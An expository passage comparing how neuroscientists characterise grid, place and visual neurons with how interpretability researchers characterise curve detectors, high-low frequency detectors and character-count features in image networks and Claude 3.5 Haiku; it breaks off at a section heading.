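Hafting and colleagues recorded 211 neurons from 14 rats, including 45 neurons from six rats in the large arena. The rats chased food pellets while a camera tracked a light on their heads. For each neuron, the researchers plotted the rat's path with a dot wherever the neuron fired, then made a colour-coded map of its firing rate. They smoothed the maps with a Gaussian of width 3 cm and defined a firing field as a connected area of at least 225 cm² in which the rate exceeded 20% of the peak (Hafting 2005, *Supplementary Methods*). All 45 neurons in the large arena fired at the corners of equilateral triangles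 that tiled the floor.

To measure this regularity, they computed a spatial autocorrelogram for each neuron. This involves taking two copies of the rate map, shifting one of them, and calculating the correlation between the firing rates wherever the copies overlap:

$$\rho(\boldsymbol{\tau})=\operatorname{corr}\big(\lambda(\mathbf{x}),\,\lambda(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\tau})\big)$$

Here $\lambda(\mathbf{x})$ is the smoothed rate at position $\mathbf{x}$, and $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ is the shift. With no shift, the correlation is 1. As the shift grows, it falls, then rises again when the firing fields of one copy land on those of the other. A hexagonal lattice therefore produces a central peak surrounded by six others, wherever its fields lie in the arena.

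The distance from the central peak to its neighbours ranged from 39 to 73 cm across neurons, but within a single neuron's grid its standard deviation averaged only 3.2 cm. The angles between neighbouring peaks were close to 60°.

Hafting and colleagues then changed the rats' surroundings:

| Change | Neurons (rats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 m arena instead of the 2 m one | 29 (3) | Same spacing |
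| Rotating a cue card on the wall by 90° | 24 (3) | All 24 grids rotated with it |
| Turning off the lights | 33 (4) | The grids persisted, but the firing fields of most neurons shifted or blurred slightly |
| An unfamiliar room | 24 (7) | A grid from the outset, with a new orientation |

Landmarks seem to determine how the grid lines up with the room, but the grid does not need constant visual input. Hafting and colleagues thought path integration probably produced the grid. The experiment in the dark is only suggestive, because the rats had already seen the arena with the lights on and could still smell and touch it. Another test, on a straight track, suggested that smell and touch contributed little.

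### Scoring a grid

Judging hexagons by eye becomes unreliable when the fields are blurred or few. Researchers therefore compute a grid score. They take a ring of the autocorrelogram around the central peak, rotate it, and correlate the rotated version with the original. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after turns of 60° and 120°, but not after turns of 30°, 90° or 150°. A common version of the score is

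$$G=\min(c_{60},c_{120})-\max(c_{30},c_{90},c_{150})$$

where $c_{60}$ is the correlation after a 60° turn, and so on. For a perfect hexagonal lattice, $c_{60}$ and $c_{120}$ are both 1. If the other three correlations are −0.3, the score is 1.3. A perfect square lattice matches itself at 90° instead, and if its other four correlations are −0.3 it scores −1.3.

The Trondheim laboratory introduced a score of this kind in 2006 and at first counted any neuron that scored above zero as a grid cell. But a few randomly placed patches of firing can score above zero by chance. Spatial information can also be high by chance. In the 16-bin example, a neuron that fires only one spike in the whole session scores the maximum 4 bits, wherever the animal is at the time.

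Researchers usually correct for this by shuffling the data. They shift the neuron's sequence of spikes along the recording by a random amount, and move any spikes that run past the end to the beginning. This preserves the number of spikes, the bursts and the animal's path, but breaks the link between firing and location. They recompute the score after each of hundreds of shuffles, and call the neuron a place cell or grid cell only if its real score is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled scores. The neuron with a single spike fails this test because it also scores 4 bits in every shuffle.

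At that threshold, about 5% of neurons with no relation to location will still pass, or about 20 of every 400 such neurons. Shuffling also only tests whether firing is related to the animal's path. A neuron that responds to the sight of the cue card could easily pass, because the rat sees the card from some places more than others.

### What the labels leave out

A place cell's preferred location is specific to a particular environment. When a rat moves to a different room, a place cell may fire somewhere unrelated to its old location or fall silent, and two cells with neighbouring fields in the first room may have distant ones in the second. Neuroscientists call this remapping. In *Dynamics of the hippocampal ensemble code for space* (1993), Wilson and McNaughton recorded between 73 and 148 hippocampal neurons at a time and could predict a rat's movements accurately from their joint activity.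 The neurons' code for location was less reliable in a new space at first but improved quickly as the rat explored, and learning the new space left the code for the familiar one largely unchanged.

Place cells can also have more than one field, especially in large spaces. Hafting and colleagues found that some of a grid cell's fields were consistently stronger than others, with a correlation of 0.35 between peak firing rates in two sessions 15 minutes apart. Even an ideal hexagonal map therefore leaves out some of the neuron's behaviour.

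Many neurons near grid cells do not fire in a hexagonal pattern. When another laboratory recorded 351 neurons from the medial entorhinal cortex and a neighbouring region, only 26% passed the standard grid test. A further 44% had several stable firing fields with no hexagonal symmetry. As in V1, the proportions depend on where researchers record. Hafting and colleagues found a lattice in every neuron in the large arena, but they recorded from a small area where grid cells are plentiful.

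Grid cells also come in groups, each with its own spacing. In *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012), Stensola, Stensola and colleagues recorded 968 grid cells from 15 rats, with up to 186 in one rat. Earlier researchers had recorded no more than about a dozen per rat. Within each rat, spacing increased in steps from the top of the medial entorhinal cortex to the bottom. One rat's 62 grid cells clustered around spacings of 39, 48, 65 and 98 cm. Each rat had its own set of values, so the increase looked smooth when the researchers pooled the animals. They also compared the real spacings with shuffled ones to check that the clusters were not an accident of sampling.

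Cells in the same cluster, or module, had the same spacing and orientation, and differed mainly in where their lattices were centred. On average, each module's spacing was 1.42 times that of the next smaller one. This is close to $\sqrt{2}$, which would double the area of each hexagon. In the rat just described, however, the three ratios were about 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51.

The modules could also respond independently. Stensola and colleagues recorded 51 grid cells in four rats while shrinking a box from 150 × 150 cm to 150 × 100 cm by moving one wall. Grids in the module with the smallest spacing barely changed, while those in the larger modules compressed to fit the new box. Cells within a module always responded together. According to *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries*, other experiments have shown that grids can realign or rescale when all the distant cues change.

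Some grid cells, called conjunctive cells, fire at the points of a lattice only when the rat's head is facing a particular way. The Trondheim laboratory looked for them in four layers of the medial entorhinal cortex in 17 rats. It found none in layer II, where Hafting and colleagues had made most of their recordings, but they made up 66% of grid cells in layer III and 90% in layer V. Most also fired faster when the rat ran faster. This mixed selectivity varied in degree, with no clear gap between pure grid cells, conjunctive cells and pure head-direction cells.

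### Choosing between theories

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews several theories in which grid cells are simply an efficient way to encode position. Some of these theories produce hexagonal firing patterns, but their predicted cells fall into two groups with orientations 30° apart, whereas real cells in a module share one orientation. A theory can therefore match every single-neuron plot in the 2005 paper and still be wrong about how the neurons' firing patterns relate to each other.

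Dorrell and Whittington argue that the shared lattice makes sense if its purpose is path integration. Suppose cell A is active and the rat takes a step north. If all the cells in the module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, the next cell to activate is always the one whose lattice lies one step north of A's. This rule works at every point of the lattice, whereas with irregular firing fields the brain would need to learn a separate rule for each part of the room.

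The discovery of modules also helped researchers distinguish between two accounts of how the brain produces the lattice. In "oscillatory interference" models, the lattice arises from rhythms of slightly different frequencies, so neurons with wider grids should have proportionally slower rhythms. Stensola and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the two within six of the eight rats they tested. In the main alternative, an attractor network, connected neurons sustain a pattern of activity that movement signals shift. The neurons in each network must share a spacing and an orientation, because otherwise the same shift would represent different distances or directions for different cells. The existence of modules fits that prediction well, though it does not show how the neurons are connected.

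Conjunctive cells provide more direct evidence about the mechanism. In the attractor account, a cell that fires at a given location when the rat faces north passes its activity to a cell whose lattice lies slightly further north. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections between layers II and III, estimated from spike timing, match this arrangement. They also point out that interference models do not explain why conjunctive cells exist.

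Modules may also help to explain remapping. If place cells combine input from several modules, and the modules shift independently in a new room, each place cell receives a new combination of inputs. Stensola and colleagues cite simulations in which two to four modules were enough to produce almost complete remapping. Recordings from grid cells alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, because it concerns the connection between grid cells and place cells.

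### A broader single-neuron method

Studies of place cells and grid cells extended the method used in V1 to variables that no sense organ detects, such as an animal's location. Researchers can plot a neuron's activity against any variable they can measure. This makes the method far more flexible, but also makes it easier to mistake a correlate for the variable the neuron responds to. For example, a rat may well run faster in the middle of a room than near its walls, so a neuron that responds to speed could appear to respond to location.

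Numerical criteria changed how researchers classify cells. Hubel and Wiesel sorted simple from complex cells partly by judgement, so another laboratory could not easily check their counts. Anyone with a rate map can calculate a grid score and compare it with shuffled data. The calculation needs only the map, so researchers can use the same one for artificial units. But researchers still have to choose a threshold, and where cells form a continuum, as conjunctive cells do, the threshold creates a boundary that may not exist in the brain.

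Recording the same neuron in several environments further tests a description of its firing, because many descriptions fit equally well in one room. A neuron that fires in the north-east corner of a box might respond to that corner, to a certain distance from two walls, or to one point of a lattice whose other points fall outside the box. Moving a wall or enlarging the floor can distinguish between these possibilities. Place cells and grid cells respond very differently to such changes, a difference that recordings in a single box could not have revealed.

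## Edge and curve detectors in image networks

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to output labels such as "beagle" or "fire engine", and nobody specifies what its individual units should respond to. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* points out that first-layer units in trained convolutional networks nevertheless often become selective for orientation and spatial frequency (how closely spaced stripes are), much like neurons in V1.

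A first-layer unit takes its input directly from pixels, so researchers can display its weights as a small picture without showing the network any images. Many of these pictures look like the Gabor functions that describe simple cells. In InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, most first-layer units are either rather messy Gabor filters or units that compare colours. The Gabor filters usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other. Since a unit cannot output a negative number, one member of a pair responds when the left side of an edge is brighter, and the other when the right side is. Some second-layer units add both outputs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is brighter and largely regardless of its exact position. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar arrangement for complex cells.

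Part of this resemblance comes from the network's design, since a unit with a small receptive field must have a local filter, but the preference for an orientation comes from training.

### Why natural images lead to edge filters

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, showed that similar filters can arise without any labels. They cut small patches from photographs of natural scenes and used an algorithm to learn a dictionary of patterns, $\phi_1, \phi_2$ and so on. The algorithm reconstructs each patch $I$ by adding up the patterns in amounts $a_1, a_2$ and so on, and tries to minimise

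$$E=\sum_{x}\Big[I(x)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $x$ runs over the pixels. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which favours descriptions that use only a few patterns. $S$ can be the absolute value of $a_i$, for example, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. For each batch of patches, the algorithm finds the best amounts, then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It also has to control the patterns' size, because otherwise it could escape the penalty by making the patterns huge and the amounts tiny.

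A row of four pixels is enough to see why the photographs matter. Suppose that one dictionary has a pattern for each single pixel, and another has four striped patterns of the same overall size: (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Both can reconstruct any patch perfectly, so only the penalty differs:

| Patch | Penalty with single pixels | Penalty with stripes |
|---|---|---|
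| An edge (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4λ | 2λ |
| An isolated bright spot (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1λ | 2λ |

If more than a third of the patches are edges and the rest are spots, the stripes give a sparser code overall. Photographs contain many edges, because objects have outlines, and very few isolated bright pixels. When Olshausen and Field ran their algorithm on real patches, most of the patterns it learned were local, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

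So brains and image networks may reach similar filters because they receive similar images. They need not share a goal. A classifier's training usually includes no explicit reward for sparse activity, and the 1996 result shows that sparseness is enough to produce such filters, not that the brain optimises for it. Because several different goals lead to Gabor filters, finding them in a system says little about what the system is for. (Interpretability researchers later reused the same two terms, reconstruction error and a sparseness penalty, to train sparse autoencoders on activations instead of photographs.)

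### Three claims about networks

Printing the weights works only in the first layer. A unit in the fourth layer has weights on other units, so a picture of them means nothing until one knows what those units respond to. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI set out to work through InceptionV1 layer by layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about what researchers would find in neural networks:

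- Features are the basic elements of a network. They correspond to directions in activation space, and often to single units.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Many researchers doubted even the first of Olah and colleagues' claims. Some thought image networks respond mainly to texture, and that people had misread the units that seemed to respond to meaningful things.

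Curve detectors made a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edge detectors, which hardly anyone disputed. Curves are also easy to draw, and the detectors are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

### Ten units that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in the layer mixed3b. Each unit responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, though it tolerates a wide range of radii. The researchers wanted to show that curves themselves cause the response, that many kinds of curve do so, that the units have no important second function, and that the ten together cover every orientation.

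The researchers first used feature visualisation. This procedure starts with an image of random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. It produced a curve for all ten units, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images. Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered by luck that a neuron responded to an edge, could not have calculated the best stimulus, because that requires knowing how each point of light would change the neuron's firing.

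An artificial image may not be typical of what activates a unit in practice, so the researchers also used photographs from ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train InceptionV1. They focused on one unit, 3b:379, which is active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. Images that strongly activated the unit reliably showed curves in the right orientation. Flatter or tilted curves activated it weakly, straight lines left it near its threshold, and curves turned by more than 45° inhibited it most.

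Strong activations are rare, however, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of that output. The other 45% came from images labelled as something else, though the researchers thought labelling errors accounted for much of it. Faint curves were hard to judge, and after hundreds of images Cammarata was seeing afterimages of curves.

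Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To test this, the researchers multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that unit's exact contribution to the total input to 3b:379. Visualizations generated from these contributions showed the curved outline of a clock but not the rest of it. They also revealed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many units in the previous layer respond to curves themselves, and a visualization built from their preferences is likely to contain curves.

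The next experiment resembles the tests of orientation in V1. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. The unit's response followed a bell-shaped tuning curve, and as it faded, the next unit's response grew. The units have to cover all 360° because a curve, unlike a stripe, looks different after half a turn. Their coverage had two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features instead of units, and found curve features in the gaps that a researcher examining only single units would have missed.

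Finally, Cammarata and colleagues drew their own stimuli. Simple curves of varying orientation and radius produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changes in colour, brightness or filling made little difference. The units also responded to angles when one arm lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. This gradual increase is good evidence that the units respond to curvature and not to any shape in the right place.

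In the same drawings, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could alter the activation by several standard deviations. The tuning looks smooth when averaged over many photographs, but the response to a particular image can be erratic.

### From the weights to a rebuilt circuit

Cells in V1 have tuning curves too, but in InceptionV1 researchers can read how the network produces them. The network combines Gabor filters into detectors for short lines, those into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and those into full curve detectors. A small-curve unit connects to a full curve unit through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units have the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc in the shape of the preferred curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. A small curve anywhere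 along the arc therefore excites the full detector. Small-curve units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

The inhibition seems to remove what Cammarata and colleagues call echoes, which are the weak responses of curve units in the earlier layer to curves facing the opposite way. The ten later units have no echoes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each early unit outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and that a later unit takes the output of one early unit and subtracts the output of the early unit for the opposite curve. For its preferred curve, the later unit gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For the opposite curve, it gets 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which it turns into 0.

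Hubel and Wiesel could only draw a wiring diagram of this kind, and even Reid and Alonso's later recordings could not list every input to a neuron and its exact strength. The weights in InceptionV1 still need some interpretation, because each grid combines two steps of the calculation and ignores a nonlinearity between them. The researchers also did not understand many of the smaller weights.

The best evidence that researchers understood the main curve-detecting circuits is that they could build replacements. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a short Python program that sets the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following the researchers' account of the algorithm instead of copying the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resulting curve detectors and the originals responded similarly to drawn curves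 across a range of radii and orientations. Neuroscientists could not check a diagram of cat cortex this way, because they could not build a working copy of the tissue.

The rebuilt circuit has around 50,000 parameters, so the agreement is unlikely to be a lucky fit to a few numbers. But it works much less well than the original on varied colours and textures. The team's account explains how the network can detect a clean curve, but only part of how it detects curves in photographs.

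The curve detectors are also unusually easy to interpret, though the team spent months on them instead of the week they expected. By mid-2020, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Some of the others respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and feature visualisation shows separate whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork instead of something they have in common. In another case, a layer has a clean car detector, with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units. It also makes circuits much harder to interpret, because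 if two connected units each respond to five different things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### A feature found in a network, then in mice

High-low frequency detectors were less expected than curve detectors, because physiologists already knew of curve-selective neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in the layer before the one containing the ten curve detectors. Each responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and to a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. One of them responds strongly to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and to the metal grille of a microphone.

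The team applied the same tests as for curves. They drew images with different textures on the two sides, then varied the orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen together covered the full circle. The team then examined the weights and found that all fifteen draw on the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. On one side, the fine-texture units excite the detector and the coarse-texture units inhibit it, and on the other side these effects are reversed.

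These units probably help the network find the edges of objects, especially in photographs with an out-of-focus background. The team ranked units in the next layer by the strength of their connections to the detectors, and eight of the top 20 responded to boundaries of some kind. They also found similar detectors in three other networks, each about 30% of the way from input to output.

Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains might also have high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that finding a feature first in a network and then in biology would be extremely strong evidence for their claim that different systems learn similar features.

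Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report something very close to that. They recorded many neurons in V1, trained a model to predict their responses, and used the model to generate images that looked different but should all strongly excite a given neuron. They then showed the images to mice to check the model's predictions. The method applies feature visualisation to real neurons, using a trained network in place of the wiring that nobody can read.

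Some neurons have receptive fields with two parts. One part responds to a fine texture even when the texture shifts position, and the other responds to a fixed, coarse pattern. In natural images that excite these neurons, the division between the parts tends to follow the boundary of an object. In a statement from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias contrasted these neurons with simple and complex cells, which respond to edges defined by brightness.

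This is good evidence that the same kind of feature occurs in both systems, but the match is not exact. In the network, the coarse side depends on a group of units that respond to low frequencies in general, whereas in the mouse it needs a particular pattern. The study also reveals more about the neurons' responses than about how the cortex produces them. Ding, Tran and colleagues used a map of connections between mouse neurons and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that supply their input. That fits a hierarchy like Hubel and Wiesel's, but it gives much less detail about the circuit than the list of weights available for InceptionV1. The study is one striking success for the claim that brains and networks share features, but it does not show how many they share.

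### Labelling units automatically

Months of work on ten units is impractical for a network with thousands. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had already published a much faster method, in *Network Dissection*. They assembled tens of thousands of images in which people had marked the regions that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects. For each unit, the program sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, then compares those positions with the regions marked for each concept:

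$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where either holds}}$$

The unit receives the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. For example, if a unit is active over an area of 100, dogs occupy an area of 300 and the two areas overlap by 60, the score is 60/340, or about 0.18.

The threshold is lenient. In the same example, an overlap of 16 passes, since 16/384 is just above 0.04, although 84% of the unit's strongest activity falls outside dogs. The method can also only assign labels for concepts that people marked. In InceptionV1, it links one unit most closely to cats, but closer inspection suggests that the unit responds to whiskers pointing left. As with the red and ripe apples, "cat" scores well because whiskers usually come with cats, and no better label is available.

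Network dissection supplied evidence that single units are worth studying. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of them, which carry the same information, they found far fewer concept detectors. Units are therefore easier to interpret than random directions, though other directions may be easier still. Klindt and colleagues grouped an image network's activations into clusters and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. The images that most strongly activated one of these directions were more alike than the images that most strongly activated a single unit.

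### When feature visualisations mislead

Cammarata and colleagues argued that feature visualisation reveals what causes a unit to activate, because it changes the initial noise only to raise the unit's activation. This holds for the artificial image, but the same patterns may not drive the unit when the network processes a photograph.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a feature visualisation can be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They gave a network a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on a unit's normal response to photographs, but for synthetic images it substitutes a response to something else that the researchers chose. Feature visualisation starts from noise, so the circuit treats its images as synthetic, and the resulting picture reflects only the substitute response.

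That network had been deliberately modified, and there is no reason to expect training to produce such a circuit by accident. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process visualisations very differently from photographs. They also proved that one cannot reliably predict a unit's response to other inputs from a visualisation without already knowing a good deal about the function the unit computes.

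Tests with people support the same conclusion. In the experiments that Klindt and colleagues draw on, participants study images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then guess which of two new images activates it strongly. They consistently do better after studying photographs than after studying feature visualisations.

This does not overturn the case for curve detectors, which also rests on photographs, drawings, weights and a rebuilt circuit. But it weakens the quicker approach that Cammarata and colleagues recommended for other units, which relies on a visualisation and a few photographs that strongly activate the unit.

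### Shared units in larger models

Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for similar features across networks was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several convolutional networks but had not compared networks systematically. Transformers have since become common in image processing. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined transformers far larger than those convolutional networks.

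Researchers looked for units with similar activity, which they call "Rosetta Neurons", in independently trained models. For images, they paired models that generate pictures with models that analyse them. They ran the same 50,000 images through both and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other, position by position. They counted two units as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The image models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and from 40,000 to 600,000 units.

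The number of shared units, $R$, grew with the total number of units, $x$, according to a power law:

$$R=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Over a fifteenfold increase in units, this means roughly four to seven times as many shared units, while their share of the total falls to between 26% and 44% of what it was. Language models followed a similar law. Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent trend, so the growth does not come merely from having more units to choose from.

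Units found across models also became more selective as models grew, increasingly responding to one kind of thing, while the other units remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. The features that most improve a model's performance get units largely to themselves, and these features tend to be the same across independently trained models. Less useful features share units, in combinations that differ between models. As a model grows, more features get their own units, but the number of features that share units grows faster.

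Correlation is a looser standard than the tests for curve detectors. *Zoom In* warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies can be highly correlated without representing the same feature. Two units can also be each other's closest match without being very alike. If the trend is real, researchers will find more tidy single units in larger models, but those units will make up a smaller share of the network.

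## Position features and entity units in language models

An image network receives a grid of pixels, so its input includes the position of everything in the picture. A language model receives only a list of tokens, each a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the list does not show how the text would look on a page. But in old emails, scanned articles and source code, lines often end at a fixed width, and a model trained to predict the next token has to predict these line breaks too.

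In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, places line breaks. They found features that respond to position within a line, compared them to place cells, and altered the position signal to see whether the line breaks changed.

### Where to break a line

One test passage stops after the words "also called", just before "aluminum". Its lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current one has 42. The next word needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct next token is a line break. The passage never states the limit, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

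The researchers removed the line breaks from prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability, whatever the width.

The researchers first tried probes and patching but made almost no progress. They were training probes for the wrong quantities because they did not yet know that Haiku represents the character count and the line width separately, or that the line width appears only at the newline tokens.

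They made progress with a dictionary of 10 million features learned by a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. They averaged each feature's activation at each character count to get its tuning curve. Ten features had smooth curves that depended strongly on the count. Neighbouring features have overlapping ranges, so usually two are active at a time. At the word "called", for example, one active feature had a range of about 35–55 characters and the other had a range of about 45–65. The ranges widen as the count increases.

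These ten features are directions in activation space, not units like the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. Dictionaries of other sizes also contained features with very similar ranges, so these ten are probably not an artifact of one dictionary.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. One might conclude that the model stores the count as a distance along a straight line. To check, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked at how the 150 averages were arranged. A straight line would need one dimension. The averages instead formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. (Individual tokens are less tidy. Probes that had to pick the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, about the length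 of one token.)

The ten features and the curve describe the same thing. Each feature points towards one part of the curve, and combining the two or three active features gives the points in between, so the ten features closely reproduce all 150 averages.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve works better than a line. The first is that a line has too little room. To place 150 positions along a line, a network needs either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. Transformers rescale their vectors, which makes long ones less useful. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far apart.

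The second reason has to do with how attention heads compare numbers. A head transforms the current token's vector with one matrix and an earlier token's vector with another, then takes the inner product of the two results as a score. The higher the score, the more information the head copies from the earlier token. In Haiku, some heads compare the count at the current token with the line width at an earlier newline. If both were distances along a line, the score would be their product, which keeps growing as the line fills up and has no peak near the margin. If both are angles on a circle, the head can rotate one of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each character adds 2° and that the head adds a further rotation worth five characters. For a count $i$ and a line width $k$, the score is

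$$\cos\big(2^\circ\times(k-i-5)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. The peak is very broad, but averaging this score with that of a second circle, on which each character adds 20°, makes it sharper. With a line width of 50, the three schemes give these scores:

| Characters so far | 20 | 27 | 36 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
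| One circle | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two circles | −0.06 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The second circle also creates a false peak at 27 characters. Haiku's count features and probes show similar but fainter false peaks, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They showed that ringing follows from packing many distinguishable points into a few dimensions. The circles are a fair simplification of the real curve. Describing the curve with such repeating components captures at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

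Haiku has several of these "boundary heads", each with a different offset. One responds about equally when 5 and when 17 characters remain, but the combined output of three heads separates all the values in the relevant range. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary separated the places where a line should break from the others with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

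### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count, the researchers erased the count subspace from the activations at a single early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, the researchers erased a random subspace of the same size.

They then replaced one count with another. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, the new activation in the "aluminum" passage is

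$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{42}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$$

They made this change at the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, and tried a range of values for $c$. A count of 40 or less leaves room for "aluminum", and a higher one does not. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's R². A high R² does not show that the model counts characters, because the number of tokens since the last newline would also predict the number of characters fairly well.

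To produce the count, heads in Haiku's first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by the average token length, about four characters, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Like path integration, this procedure adds up steps to get a position, but a transformer can attend to all the steps at once instead of keeping a running total as an animal must.

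This account led to the surprising prediction that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose could throw off the count. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of changes to computer code they attend to "@@" instead, and they might do the same in prose. Inserting the marker in the "aluminum" passage drew some of those heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line was no longer than before. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

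Gurnee and colleagues call these "visual illusions" but do not claim that they work as human illusions do. They used an account of the mechanism to predict a specific failure and then confirmed it by experiment, which is the best outcome on Lindsay's scale.

### Are they place cells?

Gurnee and colleagues compare their count features to place cells on a one-dimensional track. They compare the features that respond to how many characters remain with boundary cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. They also note that the widening ranges resemble how brains represent numbers. They say that the analogies are imperfect and that some aspects of the representations are specific to the constraints of the residual stream. Those constraints explain much of the geometry above. Many features must share a limited number of dimensions, which produces the ripples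 in the curve, and no single head can write a strong enough signal to build the curve alone.

The comparison to place cells mostly describes tuning curves. Gurnee and colleagues draw the same comparison with curve detectors, because in all three cases a set of elements divides up a continuous variable. If the analogy extended further, the count features might also remap, as place cells do in a new room. Lines of a different width are perhaps the closest equivalent to a new room, and the features do not seem to remap between widths. Among three features that cover roughly 20–45 characters, one responds at every width, one responds more on wide lines, and one responds mainly when the margin is close. This looks more like mixed selectivity for count and width. The features' ranges also widen as the count grows, but this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since an estimate that adds up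 many uncertain steps usually gets less precise as it grows.

"Boundary cell" is a more useful label, because it implies that the response should follow the wall when the wall moves. The boundary heads do the equivalent, detecting an approaching margin at any line width. But the researchers found these heads by tracing which features influenced the line break, and noticed the resemblance to neurons afterwards. After finding the first boundary head, they correctly predicted from the geometry of the curve that there would be more.

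### Position features in open models

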